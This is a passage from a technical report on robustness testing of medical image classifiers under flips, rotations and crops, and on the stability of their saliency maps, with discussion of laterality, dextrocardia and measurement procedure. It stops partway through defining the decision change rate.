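# Testing medical image classifiers under flips, rotations and similar changes, and the stability of their saliency maps

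## How the classifiers, the transformations and the saliency maps work

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest radiograph, and returns a score for each finding on a fixed list, such as pneumonia, fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which contain millions of internal numbers (weights) that developers set by training the network on labelled images. Developers propose them mainly for triage and screening, where the score determines which patients' images a radiologist reads first or whether an image counts as normal.

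Such a program may give a radiograph a different score when the image is tilted by five degrees. Tilting, mirroring or cropping an image changes almost all the numbers entering the network, which can change both the score and the saliency map, the heatmap that some products lay over the image to show which regions contributed to the score.

### From pixels to a yes or no

*TorchXRayVision* (2021) describes an open-source library of chest X-ray classifiers that researchers still use as baselines. In a 16-bit radiograph, each pixel holds one of 65,536 grey levels, and the library first maps that possible range onto numbers between −1024 and 1024. It doesn't scale each image by its own darkest and brightest pixels, because stretching every image to full contrast could remove information. The model then resizes the image to the size used in training, which is 224 by 224 pixels for the library's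 DenseNet networks. It uses bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the four nearest old ones. A radiograph 2,240 pixels wide is therefore reduced to a tenth of its resolution in each direction before the network processes it.

That network is a stack of layers. In a convolutional network, as Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe it, each layer slides a set of small learned filters over the output of the layer before, sets negative responses to zero (an operation known as ReLU) and often keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. The results are feature maps, ever coarser grids that record where in the image each filter responded. The last layer condenses them into one number per finding, 18 in this library. This number is the logit. It can take any value, and the sigmoid function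 squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function converts a logit $z$ of 0 to a score of 0.5 and a logit of 2 to 0.88. These scores may not be accurate probabilities, so the share of images scoring 0.88 that show the disease may not be 88%. Models that must pick one class out of several use the softmax function instead, which makes the scores of all classes add up to one, so one class's score can fall just because another's logit rose.

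For each finding, the library's developers chose the threshold that maximised the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on held-out images, then rescaled the scores so that this threshold is always 0.5. If the best raw threshold is 0.2, a raw score of 0.1 becomes 0.25 and a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.75. In this example, a raw change of 0.02 becomes a change of 0.05 below the threshold but only 0.0125 above it. Anyone comparing scores before and after a transformation therefore needs to know whether the scores are raw or rescaled.

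Screening programmes usually set the threshold by sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the classifier flags, and then check the resulting specificity, the share of healthy cases it clears. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI*, did this for published classifiers on 12 datasets from six countries. With sensitivity at 95%, the best two classifiers had a specificity of only 37%.

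Most papers instead report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a diseased case scores above a healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier with a good AUROC can still make rather poor decisions. In the teaching notebook *When Explanations Lie*, a small network that separates pneumonia from normal in children's radiographs has an AUROC of 0.941 and a sensitivity of 0.987, but a specificity of 0.688. AUROC can also miss changes in decisions when images are transformed. If tilting lowered every score by 0.1, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but every case just above the threshold would change from yes to no. The decision change rate captures such changes by measuring the share of images whose thresholded decision differs before and after a transformation.

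Some systems output no score to compare. CheXagent, one of the ten models that Xu and colleagues tested, answers questions about an image in free text, which they had to parse into yes or no. A tester can count how many of such a model's decisions change, but cannot see a score moving towards the threshold.

### The transformations

A transformation, in what follows, is a defined change to an input image. The common ones all have everyday causes.

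| Transformation | How it arises | What happens to the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror flip (left-right reversal) | Export software reverses the columns; someone scans a film from the back | Exact |
| 90-degree turn | A portable detector lay sideways; a file lost its orientation tag | Exact |
| Small rotation | The patient leans, or the detector sits crooked behind a bed-bound patient | Resampled, with empty corners |
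| Shift | The patient stands off-centre | Exact for whole pixels, but one strip leaves the frame and an empty one appears opposite |
| Crop | A person or program trims the borders | Exact until the classifier resizes the result |
| Rescaling | Any classifier with a fixed input size | Resampled |
| Photographed film | Someone photographs a film on a light box with a phone | Resampled, often with slanted perspective, glare and uneven light |

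Mirrored radiographs are as old as radiography. Cotton (1912) observed in *The Right and the Wrong Side of the X-Ray Picture* that a plate is usually transparent enough to view from either side.

The last column of the table matters for interpreting a changed score. A mirror flip only rearranges pixels. In an image $W$ pixels wide, column $j$ becomes column $W+1-j$, and a second flip restores the original exactly, so a changed score is not due to lost image quality. A ten-degree rotation puts the new pixel positions between the old ones, so software has to interpolate. This blurs fine detail, and turning the image back does not undo the blur. Rotation also empties the corners of the frame, about 7% of a square image at ten degrees and about 17% at 45 degrees, and software fills them with black or with copies of the nearest edge. A changed score may then be due to the tilt, the blur or the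 filled corners, and the score alone is not enough to identify the cause.

Developers also train classifiers on transformed copies of the images, which is called augmentation. The augmentations listed for the *TorchXRayVision* networks are random rotations of up to 45 degrees, shifts of up to 15% and scale changes of up to 10%. They do not include mirror flips.

Rotating an image in software adequately imitates the tilt produced when a patient leans sideways. A test built only from such rotations does not cover patients who turn about the long axis of the body, because turning changes the projection in a way that no rearrangement of a flat image can reproduce. According to the review *AI-based radiodiagnosis using chest X-rays*, a turn to the left makes the heart appear enlarged in the standard view. Readers check for turning by looking at the spine. *Chest Radiography Pearls in Select Adult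 Congenital Heart Disease* explains that on a well-centred image, the spinous processes of the upper vertebrae lie midway between the inner ends of the collarbones.

### Invariance and equivariance

Write $x$ for the image, $T$ for the transformation and $f$ for the classifier. The output is invariant under $T$ if

$$f(Tx) = f(x)$$

A pneumonia score of 0.83 that is still 0.83 after a five-degree tilt is invariant under that tilt. A heatmap should behave differently. If the bright patch lay over the base of one lung, it should lie over the base of the same lung in the tilted image, which means that the patch has to tilt too. That is equivariance, and with $M$ for the saliency map it reads

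$$M(Tx) = T\,M(x)$$

An invariant heatmap would be a fault here, since it would stay fixed on the screen while the lung moved away underneath it.

Convolutional layers handle shifts by design. Each layer slides the same filters across the whole image, so shifting the image also shifts the feature maps, at least approximately and away from the borders. Mirroring and rotation have no such built-in mechanism. A filter that responds to left-facing edges has no automatic counterpart for right-facing ones, so the network has to learn one during training. Zeiler and Fergus ran an early test on five everyday photographs with a 2013 network, and their results partly agree with this. The output was stable under shifts and rescaling but generally not under rotation, except for objects with rotational symmetry.

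### Four ways to make a saliency map

A saliency map, or attribution map, assigns each region of an image a share of one of the model's outputs. Methods define this share differently, so two maps of the same image and output can look quite different without either being wrong.

The plain gradient is the simplest. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score. For a grey-scale image the map is

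$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}}\right|$$

where $S_c$ is the score for finding $c$ and $I_{ij}$ the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. The map is bright where a tiny change in brightness would move the score most. One backward pass through the network delivers all the derivatives at once. Taking the absolute value discards the direction, so the map does not distinguish pixels that support the finding from pixels that count against it. Simonyan and colleagues in fact computed ten maps on cropped and reflected copies of each image and averaged them, an early case of test-time augmentation: running a trained model on several transformed copies of one image and comparing or averaging the outputs.

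Gradients have a known gap, for which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a toy example. Let a function rise from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and stay flat from there on. At an input of 2 the derivative is zero, so the gradient method gives the input no credit, although the input is the only reason that the output is 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the derivative along a straight path from a neutral baseline image $x'$ to the actual image, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

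$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the toy example, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average derivative, one half, by the distance, 2, gives the input the full attribution of 1. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, the difference between the scores of the image and the baseline. Each map takes roughly 20 to 300 gradient computations.

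The choice of baseline also matters for radiographs. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, whereas *When Explanations Lie* uses mid-grey by default. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero wherever a pixel equals the baseline, so with a black baseline a fully black pixel gets no attribution, however much the score depends on it. Air is dark on a radiograph, including the air that escapes from a collapsed lung. The black corners of a rotated image also get no attribution with a black baseline, but they can get some with a grey one.

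Grad-CAM works further inside the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, on the reasoning that these combine the most abstract content with whatever spatial information is left. They compute how the score $y^c$ (before any softmax) responds to each cell of each feature map, and average over the $Z$ cells to get one weight per map:

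$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero so that only evidence in favour of the finding remains:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

A Grad-CAM map has as many cells as the feature maps do, which is 14 by 14 in VGG, a widely used network of that period. Software enlarges this grid by interpolation to cover the radiograph, producing smooth blobs that make the map look more precise than it is. On a chest image 35 centimetres wide, each cell spans 2.5 centimetres. The grid also stays fixed when the image moves, so after a shift of less than one cell, the map cannot move by exactly the same distance, even if the network treats both images alike.

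Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A sharp drop meant that the covered region had mattered. This method, called occlusion, is easy to explain to a clinician, and because it needs no derivatives, it works on a model whose internal workings are inaccessible. It is slow, since every position requires another run of the classifier, and Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman (2024), in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques*, count this as its main limitation. An 8-pixel square moving in steps of 4 pixels, the setting in *When Explanations Lie*, takes 225 runs for an image of 64 by 64 pixels and about 3,000 for one of 224 by 224. The training images also probably included no chest with a grey square on it, so part of the drop may be due to the oddness of the image.

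*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, separates a saliency map's plausibility, meaning how well it agrees with what a clinician expects, from its faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects what the model's output depends on. A map from any method can be plausible without being faithful, and a radiologist can judge only plausibility by eye. Display settings add to the difficulty because software often scales each heatmap to its own maximum, which makes a faint map look as intense as a strong one.

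### Left, right and the letter in the corner

By convention, a frontal chest radiograph appears on screen as if the viewer were facing the patient, so the patient's right is on the viewer's left and the tip of the heart normally points to the viewer's right. Laterality means which side of the patient an image, organ or finding belongs to.

The heart's position is a good clue to which side of a radiograph is the patient's left, but it isn't proof, because some people's organs are mirrored (situs inversus). Many body parts also look alike on both sides. Radiographs therefore carry a side marker, the letter L or R. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* describes a premature baby with a collapsed lung whose radiograph had no marker. The doctors opened the wrong side of the chest, and the baby died.

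Radiographers can mark the side of the body by placing a lead letter in the beam before the exposure, which is best practice, or by adding a digital one afterwards. Chung, Kumar and colleagues (2020) examined 421 radiographs from a children's imaging department in Adelaide in *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use*. About 77% had only a digital marker and 20% only a lead one. Four images had no marker, and four had one on the wrong side. Earlier audits they cite found markers missing on 1% to 41% of images.

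A mirror flip reverses a lead letter because the letter is part of the picture, and a careful reader will notice. A digital letter that software adds after the flip stays legible but marks the wrong side. A classifier processes either letter like any other pixels and can learn to use it as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* mentions models for collapsed lung that relied on a different shortcut, the chest drain used to treat the condition.

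### What a tester asks

A tester compares the outputs for the original and transformed images to check two things. The classifier's score should stay close to the original and its decision should stay on the same side of the threshold, and the saliency map should move with the image. To check the map, the tester makes an aligned comparison by undoing the transformation on the transformed image's map and laying it over the original map. A later part of this report covers how to measure the match.

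The score and the saliency map need separate tests, because either can pass while the other fails. After a transformation, the score can stay at 0.9 while the map's bright patch moves from the lung to the letter in the corner of the image. The map can also move correctly with the image while the score falls below the threshold. Both tests assume that the transformation should leave the answer unchanged, which is debatable for a mirrored chest image.

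## Deciding which transformations should leave the diagnosis unchanged

A changed score is a fault only if the correct answer stayed the same. Testers therefore have to decide beforehand whether each label should stay the same or change predictably under each transformation, and exclude any combination where nobody knows. Small tilts are fairly easy to judge, because leaning doesn't change a patient's disease. Mirror flips are much harder, and developers disagree about them. The TorchXRayVision networks were trained without mirrored chests, while the heaviest augmentation setting in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) mirrors each training image with a probability of one half.

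### Labels without a side, with a side, and about the layout

"Pneumothorax present" is a label without a side. A pneumothorax is air that has escaped into the space around a lung, and a mirror flip moves that air across the picture without removing it, so the score should be invariant. "Left pleural effusion", fluid around the left lung, is a label with a side. On the mirrored image the fluid appears around the right lung, so the score for a right effusion should now be as high as the score for a left one was before. With $T$ for the mirror flip:

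$$f_{\text{right effusion}}(Tx)=f_{\text{left effusion}}(x)$$

The label "dextrocardia" means that the heart developed in the right half of the chest and usually points right, so it depends on the image's left-right layout. Mirroring an image of a heart on the left changes the correct label from no to yes. Mirroring doesn't always reverse the label, though, because a few hearts sit in the middle of the chest and stay there when the image is flipped.

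These differences affect how a tester should count decision changes. If a classifier correctly switches from "left effusion" to "right effusion" after a mirror flip, a tester who compares only its "left effusion" decisions will count an unwanted change. For such a label, the decision change rate makes sense only if the tester compares "left" before the flip with "right" after it.

Whether a transformation should change a label depends on the label's wording, not on the organ it concerns. Doctors commonly judge an enlarged heart by the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest. A mirror flip preserves both widths, so the label "enlarged heart" should stay the same, even though the heart is lopsided. An outline of the heart, however, has to move with the image. *Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Calculation and Cardiomegaly Detection using Deep Learning Approach*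 (2020) describes networks that outline hearts and lungs to compute this ratio, and mentions mirror flips only for the lung samples.

Some transformations can also change a label while others leave it intact. *Prediction of Geometric Transformation on Cardiac MRI via Convolutional Neural Network* (2022) trained a network to recognise how a heart scan had been flipped or rotated. Flips and 90-degree rotations change that label, so they could not be used to create extra training images, but tilts of about ten degrees could. These small tilts leave the label unchanged and imitate the slight skew of real scans.

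None of the findings that the TorchXRayVision networks score specifies left or right. This makes the networks easy to test, but the side matters in hospital. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* describes the possible consequences of naming the wrong side in a report, including the removal of a patient's only functioning kidney.

Crops and shifts preserve every label as long as the finding stays in the frame. In an upright patient, a small effusion collects at the lower outer corner of the lung and a small pneumothorax at the top. Trimming the borders can remove either, and then a changed answer is correct. Rescaling can change the label when size is part of the definition. Radiologists call a round spot in the lung a nodule up to three centimetres and a mass above that, so a 2.8-centimetre nodule enlarged by 10% would measure as a mass. However, a classifier that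 shrinks all images to the same number of pixels has no fixed scale, so a tester can hardly count missing that boundary as an error.

### What is asymmetric about a chest

In a normal chest, most of the heart lies left of the midline, and its tip points left. The aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, also arches to the left. The air bubble in the stomach shows as a dark patch under the left half of the diaphragm, the sheet of muscle below the lungs. The liver fills the space under the right half, which usually sits slightly higher. The right lung has three lobes and the left lung has two. *Diagnosis of Dextrocardia with a Pictorial Rendition of Terminology and Diagnosis* (Rao and Rao, 2022) describes the right main airway as short, wide and steep, and the left as longer, narrower and closer to horizontal.

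In people with situs inversus, the liver lies on the left and the stomach on the right. If the heart has also changed sides, the condition is called situs inversus totalis, and only then does the radiograph resemble a mirrored normal chest. In isolated dextrocardia, the heart lies on the right but the stomach bubble stays on the left. Disease can also move a normal heart to the right. A collapsed right lung can pull it over, and a pneumothorax or effusion on the left can push it. Rao and Rao call this dextroposition and distinguish it from dextrocardia. The windpipe usually shifts with the heart, and the tip of the heart still tends to point left. A dataset that labels every heart in the right half of the chest as dextrocardia therefore mixes people born with the condition with people who may need urgent treatment.

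The lungs alone are asymmetric enough for mirroring to make a measurable difference. In *A Study on the Development of a System for Preventing Left-Right Reversal*, Okada (2025) used a network to outline the lungs on 50 chest radiographs from a Japanese hospital. The match between two outlines was scored as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The score was 0.64 between mirrored and original images, compared with 0.94 between unmirrored images.

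### Measuring whether mirroring leaves a trace

Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Chirality*, offer a general way to find out whether mirroring changes a type of image. Training on mirrored copies, they point out, assumes that each image is as likely to occur as its mirror image. With $D$ for the distribution of images:

$$D(x) = D(Tx)$$

They call the extent to which a collection of images violates this equation its visual chirality. This is a property of the whole collection and can't be determined from the shape of a single object. A left hand differs from its mirror image, but photographs show left and right hands about equally often, so a mirrored photograph of a hand looks like any other. Chest images are different because hardly anyone has mirrored chest anatomy.

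Researchers trained a network to tell images from their mirrored copies, a task where guessing would be right half the time. The network reached 92% accuracy on Instagram photographs of people, but heatmaps of the evidence it used often highlighted corners of the picture with no interesting content. JPEG compression had left traces there. It processes an image in small blocks from the top left, so an incomplete block can end up at the right edge, and mirroring moves it to the left. Accuracy fell to 80% with randomly cropped images and to 74% without photographs containing text. The remaining cues included shirt buttons and wristwatches. Faces also provided useful cues, and the network reached 81% on one collection of portraits and 60% on another that it had not trained on.

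Accuracy was higher for chest radiographs than for any of these. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *An Accuracy Evaluation on Convolutional Neural Network Assessment of Orientation Reversal*, took 111,622 chest radiographs from a public American dataset, shrank them to 64 by 64 pixels and mirrored half. Their network correctly classified 97.9% of the 22,324 test images as mirrored or unmirrored. A simple rule that located the heart by counting bright pixels on either side reached 66% at best. Side markers may have helped the network, since a letter is illegible at that size but still shows up as a bright speck in one corner. However, the network's mistakes seemed to fall on images with a blurred heart outline or a lot of arm in view, which suggests that it relied heavily on anatomy.

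High accuracy in this kind of experiment means that mirroring makes a detectable difference to the images, so a disease classifier could react to it. Whether the classifier should react is a medical question that can't be decided from the accuracy, because a compression trace would be enough to make the accuracy high.

### Two views of the mirrored chest

One view is that a mirrored image still shows the finding, so the diagnosis should not change. *Reflection Invariance* (Henderson and Izquierdo, 2018) makes the general case for photographs, arguing that people recognise a city even when its picture is mirrored and that software should too. It showed that software often didn't. One public system identified a large picture of Tower Bridge as a drawbridge and its mirror image as a church. *COVID-19 Classification of X-ray Images Using Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applied the same reasoning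 to chests and trained on mirrored radiographs because COVID-19 affects both lungs alike.

The opposing view is that a classifier may reasonably change its output when a chest image is mirrored, because the mirrored anatomy is extremely rare or doesn't occur in any patient. Radiologists notice the reversal and would report a mirrored normal chest as dextrocardia.

For labels without a side, the first view has the better argument, although symmetry of the disease is a weak reason for it. A pneumothorax usually affects one lung, but its label stays correct after a mirror flip, just as a COVID-19 label does. The flip can still change how hard the finding is to recognise. *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images* (2020) accepts that most diseases look similar in either lung but makes exceptions for the shape of the heart and for diseases confined to one lobe, and it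 recommends asking radiologists. For example, mirroring moves pneumonia in the middle lobe of the right lung to the left lung, which has no middle lobe. The image still shows pneumonia, so "no pneumonia" is still wrong, but the classifier has probably never encountered pneumonia of that shape on that side. A tester should count the error and report it as a weakness on mirrored files, without assuming that the classifier will fail as often on ordinary patients.

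Whether a label such as "left effusion" should change when the image is mirrored depends on what the mirrored image represents. If it represents a patient with reversed organs (situs inversus), the effusion is on the right. If it represents an ordinary patient whose image was stored the wrong way round, the effusion is still on the left. A classifier might use the position of the heart to infer that the file is mirrored and keep answering "left". That would be correct for the misfiled image but wrong for the patient with situs inversus, who could then get a needle in the wrong side. It is safer to require the classifier to swap left and right when the image is mirrored, and to use separate software to detect reversed files.

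For dextrocardia, an output that holds under a mirror flip is simply wrong, whichever view one takes.

### How often a mirrored-looking chest is real

How much weight to give patients with mirrored organs depends on how rare they are compared with filing errors. In *Prevalence and cardiovascular phenotypes of dextrocardia and situs inversus among 277,396 adults* (2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues searched the records of a health check-up programme in Beijing and found 43 people with dextrocardia, 38 with situs inversus and 29 with both. Only those 29, about 1.05 in 10,000 people, have the fully mirrored layout.

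Let $p$ be that prevalence and $e$ the share of images that someone stores mirrored by mistake. A chest looks mirrored if a normal patient's image was subject to an error, or if a patient with reversed organs has a correctly stored image. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a mirrored-looking chest is an image error is

$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{looks mirrored})=\frac{e(1-p)}{e(1-p)+p(1-e)}$$

Suppose that one image in 1,000 is mirrored by mistake. A million images would then include about 1,000 wrongly mirrored normal chests and 104 genuinely mirrored ones, so an image in which the chest looks mirrored would have about a 91% chance of being an error. The 95% confidence interval for the prevalence of genuinely mirrored chests, 0.7 to 1.4 per 10,000, gives a range of 88% to 93%.

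The assumed error rate matters far more. At one in 10,000 the chance of an error falls to 49%, and at one in 100,000 to 9%. Error rates in research archives can be much higher than any of these. *MammoClean* (Zafari, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found the wrong orientation in about 28% of the images in CBIS-DDSM, a public collection of scanned mammograms. The chance of an error also depends on which patients are imaged. Few adults attending a check-up have severe heart defects, and a children's heart clinic will see reversed organs far more often than Beijing's check-up centres do.

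An ordinary data-entry error can reverse a chest radiograph. The X-ray beam can pass through the patient from back to front or from front to back, and imaging software uses the recorded direction to decide whether to mirror the image. Lee and colleagues explain that if a radiographer enters the wrong direction, the image is stored reversed, and doctors may mistake it for dextrocardia, in which the heart is on the right side of the chest. A side marker added afterwards can also be wrong. In the case that Radiopaedia's *Spurious dextrocardia* describes, someone saved a mirrored radiograph and then placed the marker on the wrong side, and only earlier images revealed that the heart was in its normal place. Radiology Masterclass' *Dextrocardia with situs inversus* pairs a genuine case with a mirrored, mislabelled image of a normal patient. The two images look alike, and feeling for the heartbeat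 showed which side each patient's heart was on. Bickle, in *Situs inversus*, advises checking old images before making the diagnosis.

Flipping and labelling errors can also hide situs inversus. In *Situs inversus on flipped and incorrectly labelled chest x-ray*, Knipe describes a 30-year-old woman with the condition whose radiograph was archived mirrored, with an R marker on her left side. The mirroring cancels out her reversed anatomy, so the heart and the marker both appear where a reader expects them. No classifier could detect the error from that image alone, because the layout looks normal.

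Some diagnoses that don't specify a side are more likely in a genuinely reversed chest, but by the same numbers, this justifies only a small change in score. Rao and Rao put congenital heart disease at 8 per 1,000 births in general and at 3 to 10% in people with situs inversus totalis. If one image in 1,000 is mirrored by mistake, only about 9% of mirrored-looking chests are genuinely reversed, so the expected rate of heart defects among all mirrored-looking chests is between 1.0 and 1.7%, against 0.8% for everyone. A classifier of heart defects would be right to raise its score by about that difference. The rare-patient view can't justify a drop in a pneumonia score from 0.83 to 0.3.

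### Organs that only look symmetric

Mirroring seems easier to justify for the eyes than for the chest. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to image a cross-section of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In a horizontal section, the side nearer the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, is on the right for a right eye and on the left for a left eye. A mirrored scan of a left eye should therefore look like a scan of a right eye, and it does look that way to human readers.

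Kang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Asymmetry between right and left optical coherence tomography images*, tested whether networks could tell mirrored left-eye images from right-eye images, using 129,546 images from one Korean hospital. The three networks they trained were correct on 90.33%, 88.20% and 92.68% of test images. As a control, the researchers randomly divided right-eye images into two groups, and a network trained to tell the groups apart was correct on only 50.82%, no better than guessing.

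Anatomy may not account for all of that 90%, because every left-eye image was mirrored and no right-eye image was. If the scanner shades its images slightly from one side to the other, mirroring would reverse the shading in the left eyes only, creating a cue much like the compression traces that Lin and colleagues found. Kang and colleagues repeated the test with the right eyes mirrored instead and got 90.24%, but that swap only reverses every image and would leave such a cue intact. Their vertical sections are better evidence because they involve no mirroring, and a network still classified 86.57% of them correctly as right or left.

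Repeated scans raise another doubt. The collection holds about seven horizontal images per patient, and the researchers describe dividing the data by image. If scans of one eye ended up in both the training and the test set, the network could have matched them and assigned the side it had learned for that eye. The random control would not reveal this, because it spreads the scans of one eye across both groups. The images also came from one scanner model. The study gives good reason to distrust visual judgements of symmetry, but it is weaker evidence of how asymmetric retinas are.

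Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should take care when mirroring images for diseases of the macula, the centre of the retina. But mirroring can also help. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) describes a model that predicts a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. The model improved when the researchers mirrored every right eye to look like a left one, arguably because each structure then appeared in nearly the same place. These findings are compatible because left and right eyes can differ in ways that a network detects but that have no bearing on the label. If the diagnosis doesn't depend on which eye is affected, the tester should still expect the score to stay the same after mirroring, and treat a change as a sign that the classifier uses some of that asymmetry.

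### Images with other conventions

Left and right breasts mirror each other, so mammography software often flips the images of one side. Zafari and colleagues mirror all images of right breasts so that every image faces the same way. To test whether orientation matters, they trained three network designs to recognise cancer from four views per patient, two of each breast. They trained each design on images in their original orientations, in a uniform orientation, and with some mirrored at random. Random mirroring lowered performance in nearly every comparison, and the uniform orientation improved on the original one.

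The tester therefore needs to know at what point in the software the mirror flip is applied. MammoClean, the group's preparation software, finds the breast by comparing how much the brightness varies along the two edges of the image. It would undo a tester's mirror flip before the image reached the classifier, so the test would pass without the classifier ever receiving a mirrored image. Software that relies on the side recorded in the file would pass the image to the classifier still mirrored. Mirroring only one of the four views also creates an examination that no patient could produce, and it can disturb the comparison between the two breasts. A fairer test mirrors all four and swaps the labels "left" and "right". Zafari and colleagues warn that another change, elastic deformation, which stretches the image unevenly, may alter the features that indicate cancer.

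Close-up photographs of skin have no fixed orientation, because the doctor can hold the camera at any angle. Neither do pathology slides, which hold thin slices of tissue that a technician may lay on the glass either way round. A mole or a cluster of tumour cells is the same finding after any mirror flip or rotation, so the tester can require the classifier's score to stay the same too. Photographs that show a whole hand or face are an exception if the label specifies left or right.

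Ultrasound images have a fixed top, since the probe touches the skin there and depth increases downwards. Gallstones cast a dark shadow below them, away from the probe. An upside-down image puts the shadow above the stone, which is physically wrong, and no patient or filing error is likely to produce such an image. Left and right depend on how the operator holds the probe and on the conventions of the specialty, so mirrored images do occur. Mirroring leaves most findings unchanged, but the doctor may be looking for the layout itself. Rao and Rao use ultrasound to see which side of the spine the aorta and the body's largest vein are on, because their positions help to reveal reversed organs.

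| Modality | Transformation | Expected behaviour | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiograph | Mirror flip, label without a side | Score holds | The finding is still in the image; disease of a single lobe may be harder to recognise |
| Chest radiograph | Mirror flip, label with a side | Left and right scores swap | The finding appears on the other side |
| Chest radiograph | Mirror flip, dextrocardia | Answer reverses, unless the heart lies in the middle | The label describes the layout |
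| Chest radiograph | Small rotation | Score holds for all three kinds of label | Patients lean and detectors sit crooked |
| Chest radiograph | Shift or crop | Score holds if the finding stays in the frame | Trimming can remove a small effusion or pneumothorax |
| Heart MRI, label is the orientation | Mirror flip or 90-degree turn | Answer changes to the new orientation | The transformation is what the network has to recognise |
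| Retinal OCT or photograph | Mirror flip | Disease score holds; "right eye" becomes "left eye" | The eyes are near mirror images, with differences that networks may detect |
| Mammogram | Mirror flip of all views | Cancer score holds; left and right swap | Breasts form mirrored pairs; the software may undo the mirror flip |
| Mammogram | Mirror flip of one view | No fixed expectation | The views no longer fit together |
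| Skin close-up or pathology slide | Mirror flip or any rotation | Score holds | The image has no fixed orientation |
| Ultrasound | Mirror flip | Score holds for labels without a side; sides and layout reverse | Left and right depend on the probe and on convention |
| Ultrasound | Upside-down image | Leave out of the test | Shadows would point towards the probe |

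## Measuring how much predictions change

After a tester has decided which labels should stay the same, swap or reverse, several measurement choices can still hide real changes in the predictions or create false ones.

### The procedure

The tester first fixes the model, the preprocessing and the threshold. The threshold should be the one the clinic will use, chosen using images outside the test. Retuning it after the transformation is a common error. If tilting lowers every score by the same amount, lowering the threshold to match restores every original decision, and the tester reports a stable classifier. But hospital software applies the same threshold to straight and tilted images, so some decisions could still change in the clinic.

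Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, avoided this error with networks that separate melanoma from harmless moles. They chose the threshold at which the network's sensitivity matched that of dermatologists, then used that threshold for all transformed copies. The threshold was a melanoma probability of 20.9% on one set of lesions and 31.0% on another. They chose each threshold using the same lesions they then tested, which a tester with more data could avoid.

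Scoring the untouched images twice is also useful. If the two runs give different predictions, the software contains some randomness, which the tester should switch off or measure before attributing changes in the predictions to the transformation.

The tester next chooses the transformations and their ranges, which should match the images that the classifier will receive. For tilt, a tester can measure the angle of the spine on a few hundred of the hospital's own radiographs and use a range that covers nearly all of them. Copying a range from computer-vision research is another common error. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated everyday photographs by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size. If a clinic's images never tilt beyond 8 degrees, a failure at 28 degrees reveals little about how the classifier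 will perform there, and averaging over such a wide range can hide failures at 3 degrees.

The transformation should act on the full-resolution image, before any resizing or cropping, because a misfiled or tilted radiograph passes through all of those steps too. The order doesn't always matter. Lin and colleagues show that the question is whether the transformation $T$ and the processing step $J$ commute:

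$$J(Tx)=T(Jx)$$

A tester can apply the flip and the processing step in both orders and subtract one result from the other. If the difference is zero everywhere, either order will do. JPEG compression generally fails this check for mirror flips, and so does demosaicing, the step in which a colour camera fills in the colours that each sensor pixel did not record. Random cropping removes the trace of either step alone but not of both together, so it isn't enough for photographs of skin. Saving only the mirrored copies as new JPEG files also compresses them a second time, unlike the originals. The tester should pass the mirrored pixels straight to the classifier or recompress both versions.

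The tester then runs both versions of every image, stores each pair of scores and computes the measures described below. To estimate the uncertainty of each measure, the tester uses a bootstrap by patient, because images from the same patient are not independent. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reports that the public collection ChestX-ray14 holds 112,120 radiographs from 30,805 patients, or about 3.6 per patient. If a pacemaker or a curved spine makes the classifier's predictions unstable on one of a patient's radiographs, it probably will on the others, so treating them as independent makes the results look too certain. The bootstrap draws patients at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many patients as the original. Each time a patient is drawn, all their images are added to the sample, in both versions.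 The tester recomputes the measure on this sample, repeats the draw and calculation perhaps 2,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

### What each measure counts

The change in AUROC shows only whether the ranking held, not whether individual patients kept their answers. For that, let $d(x)$ be 1 if the classifier flags image $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Over $n$ images, the decision change rate is

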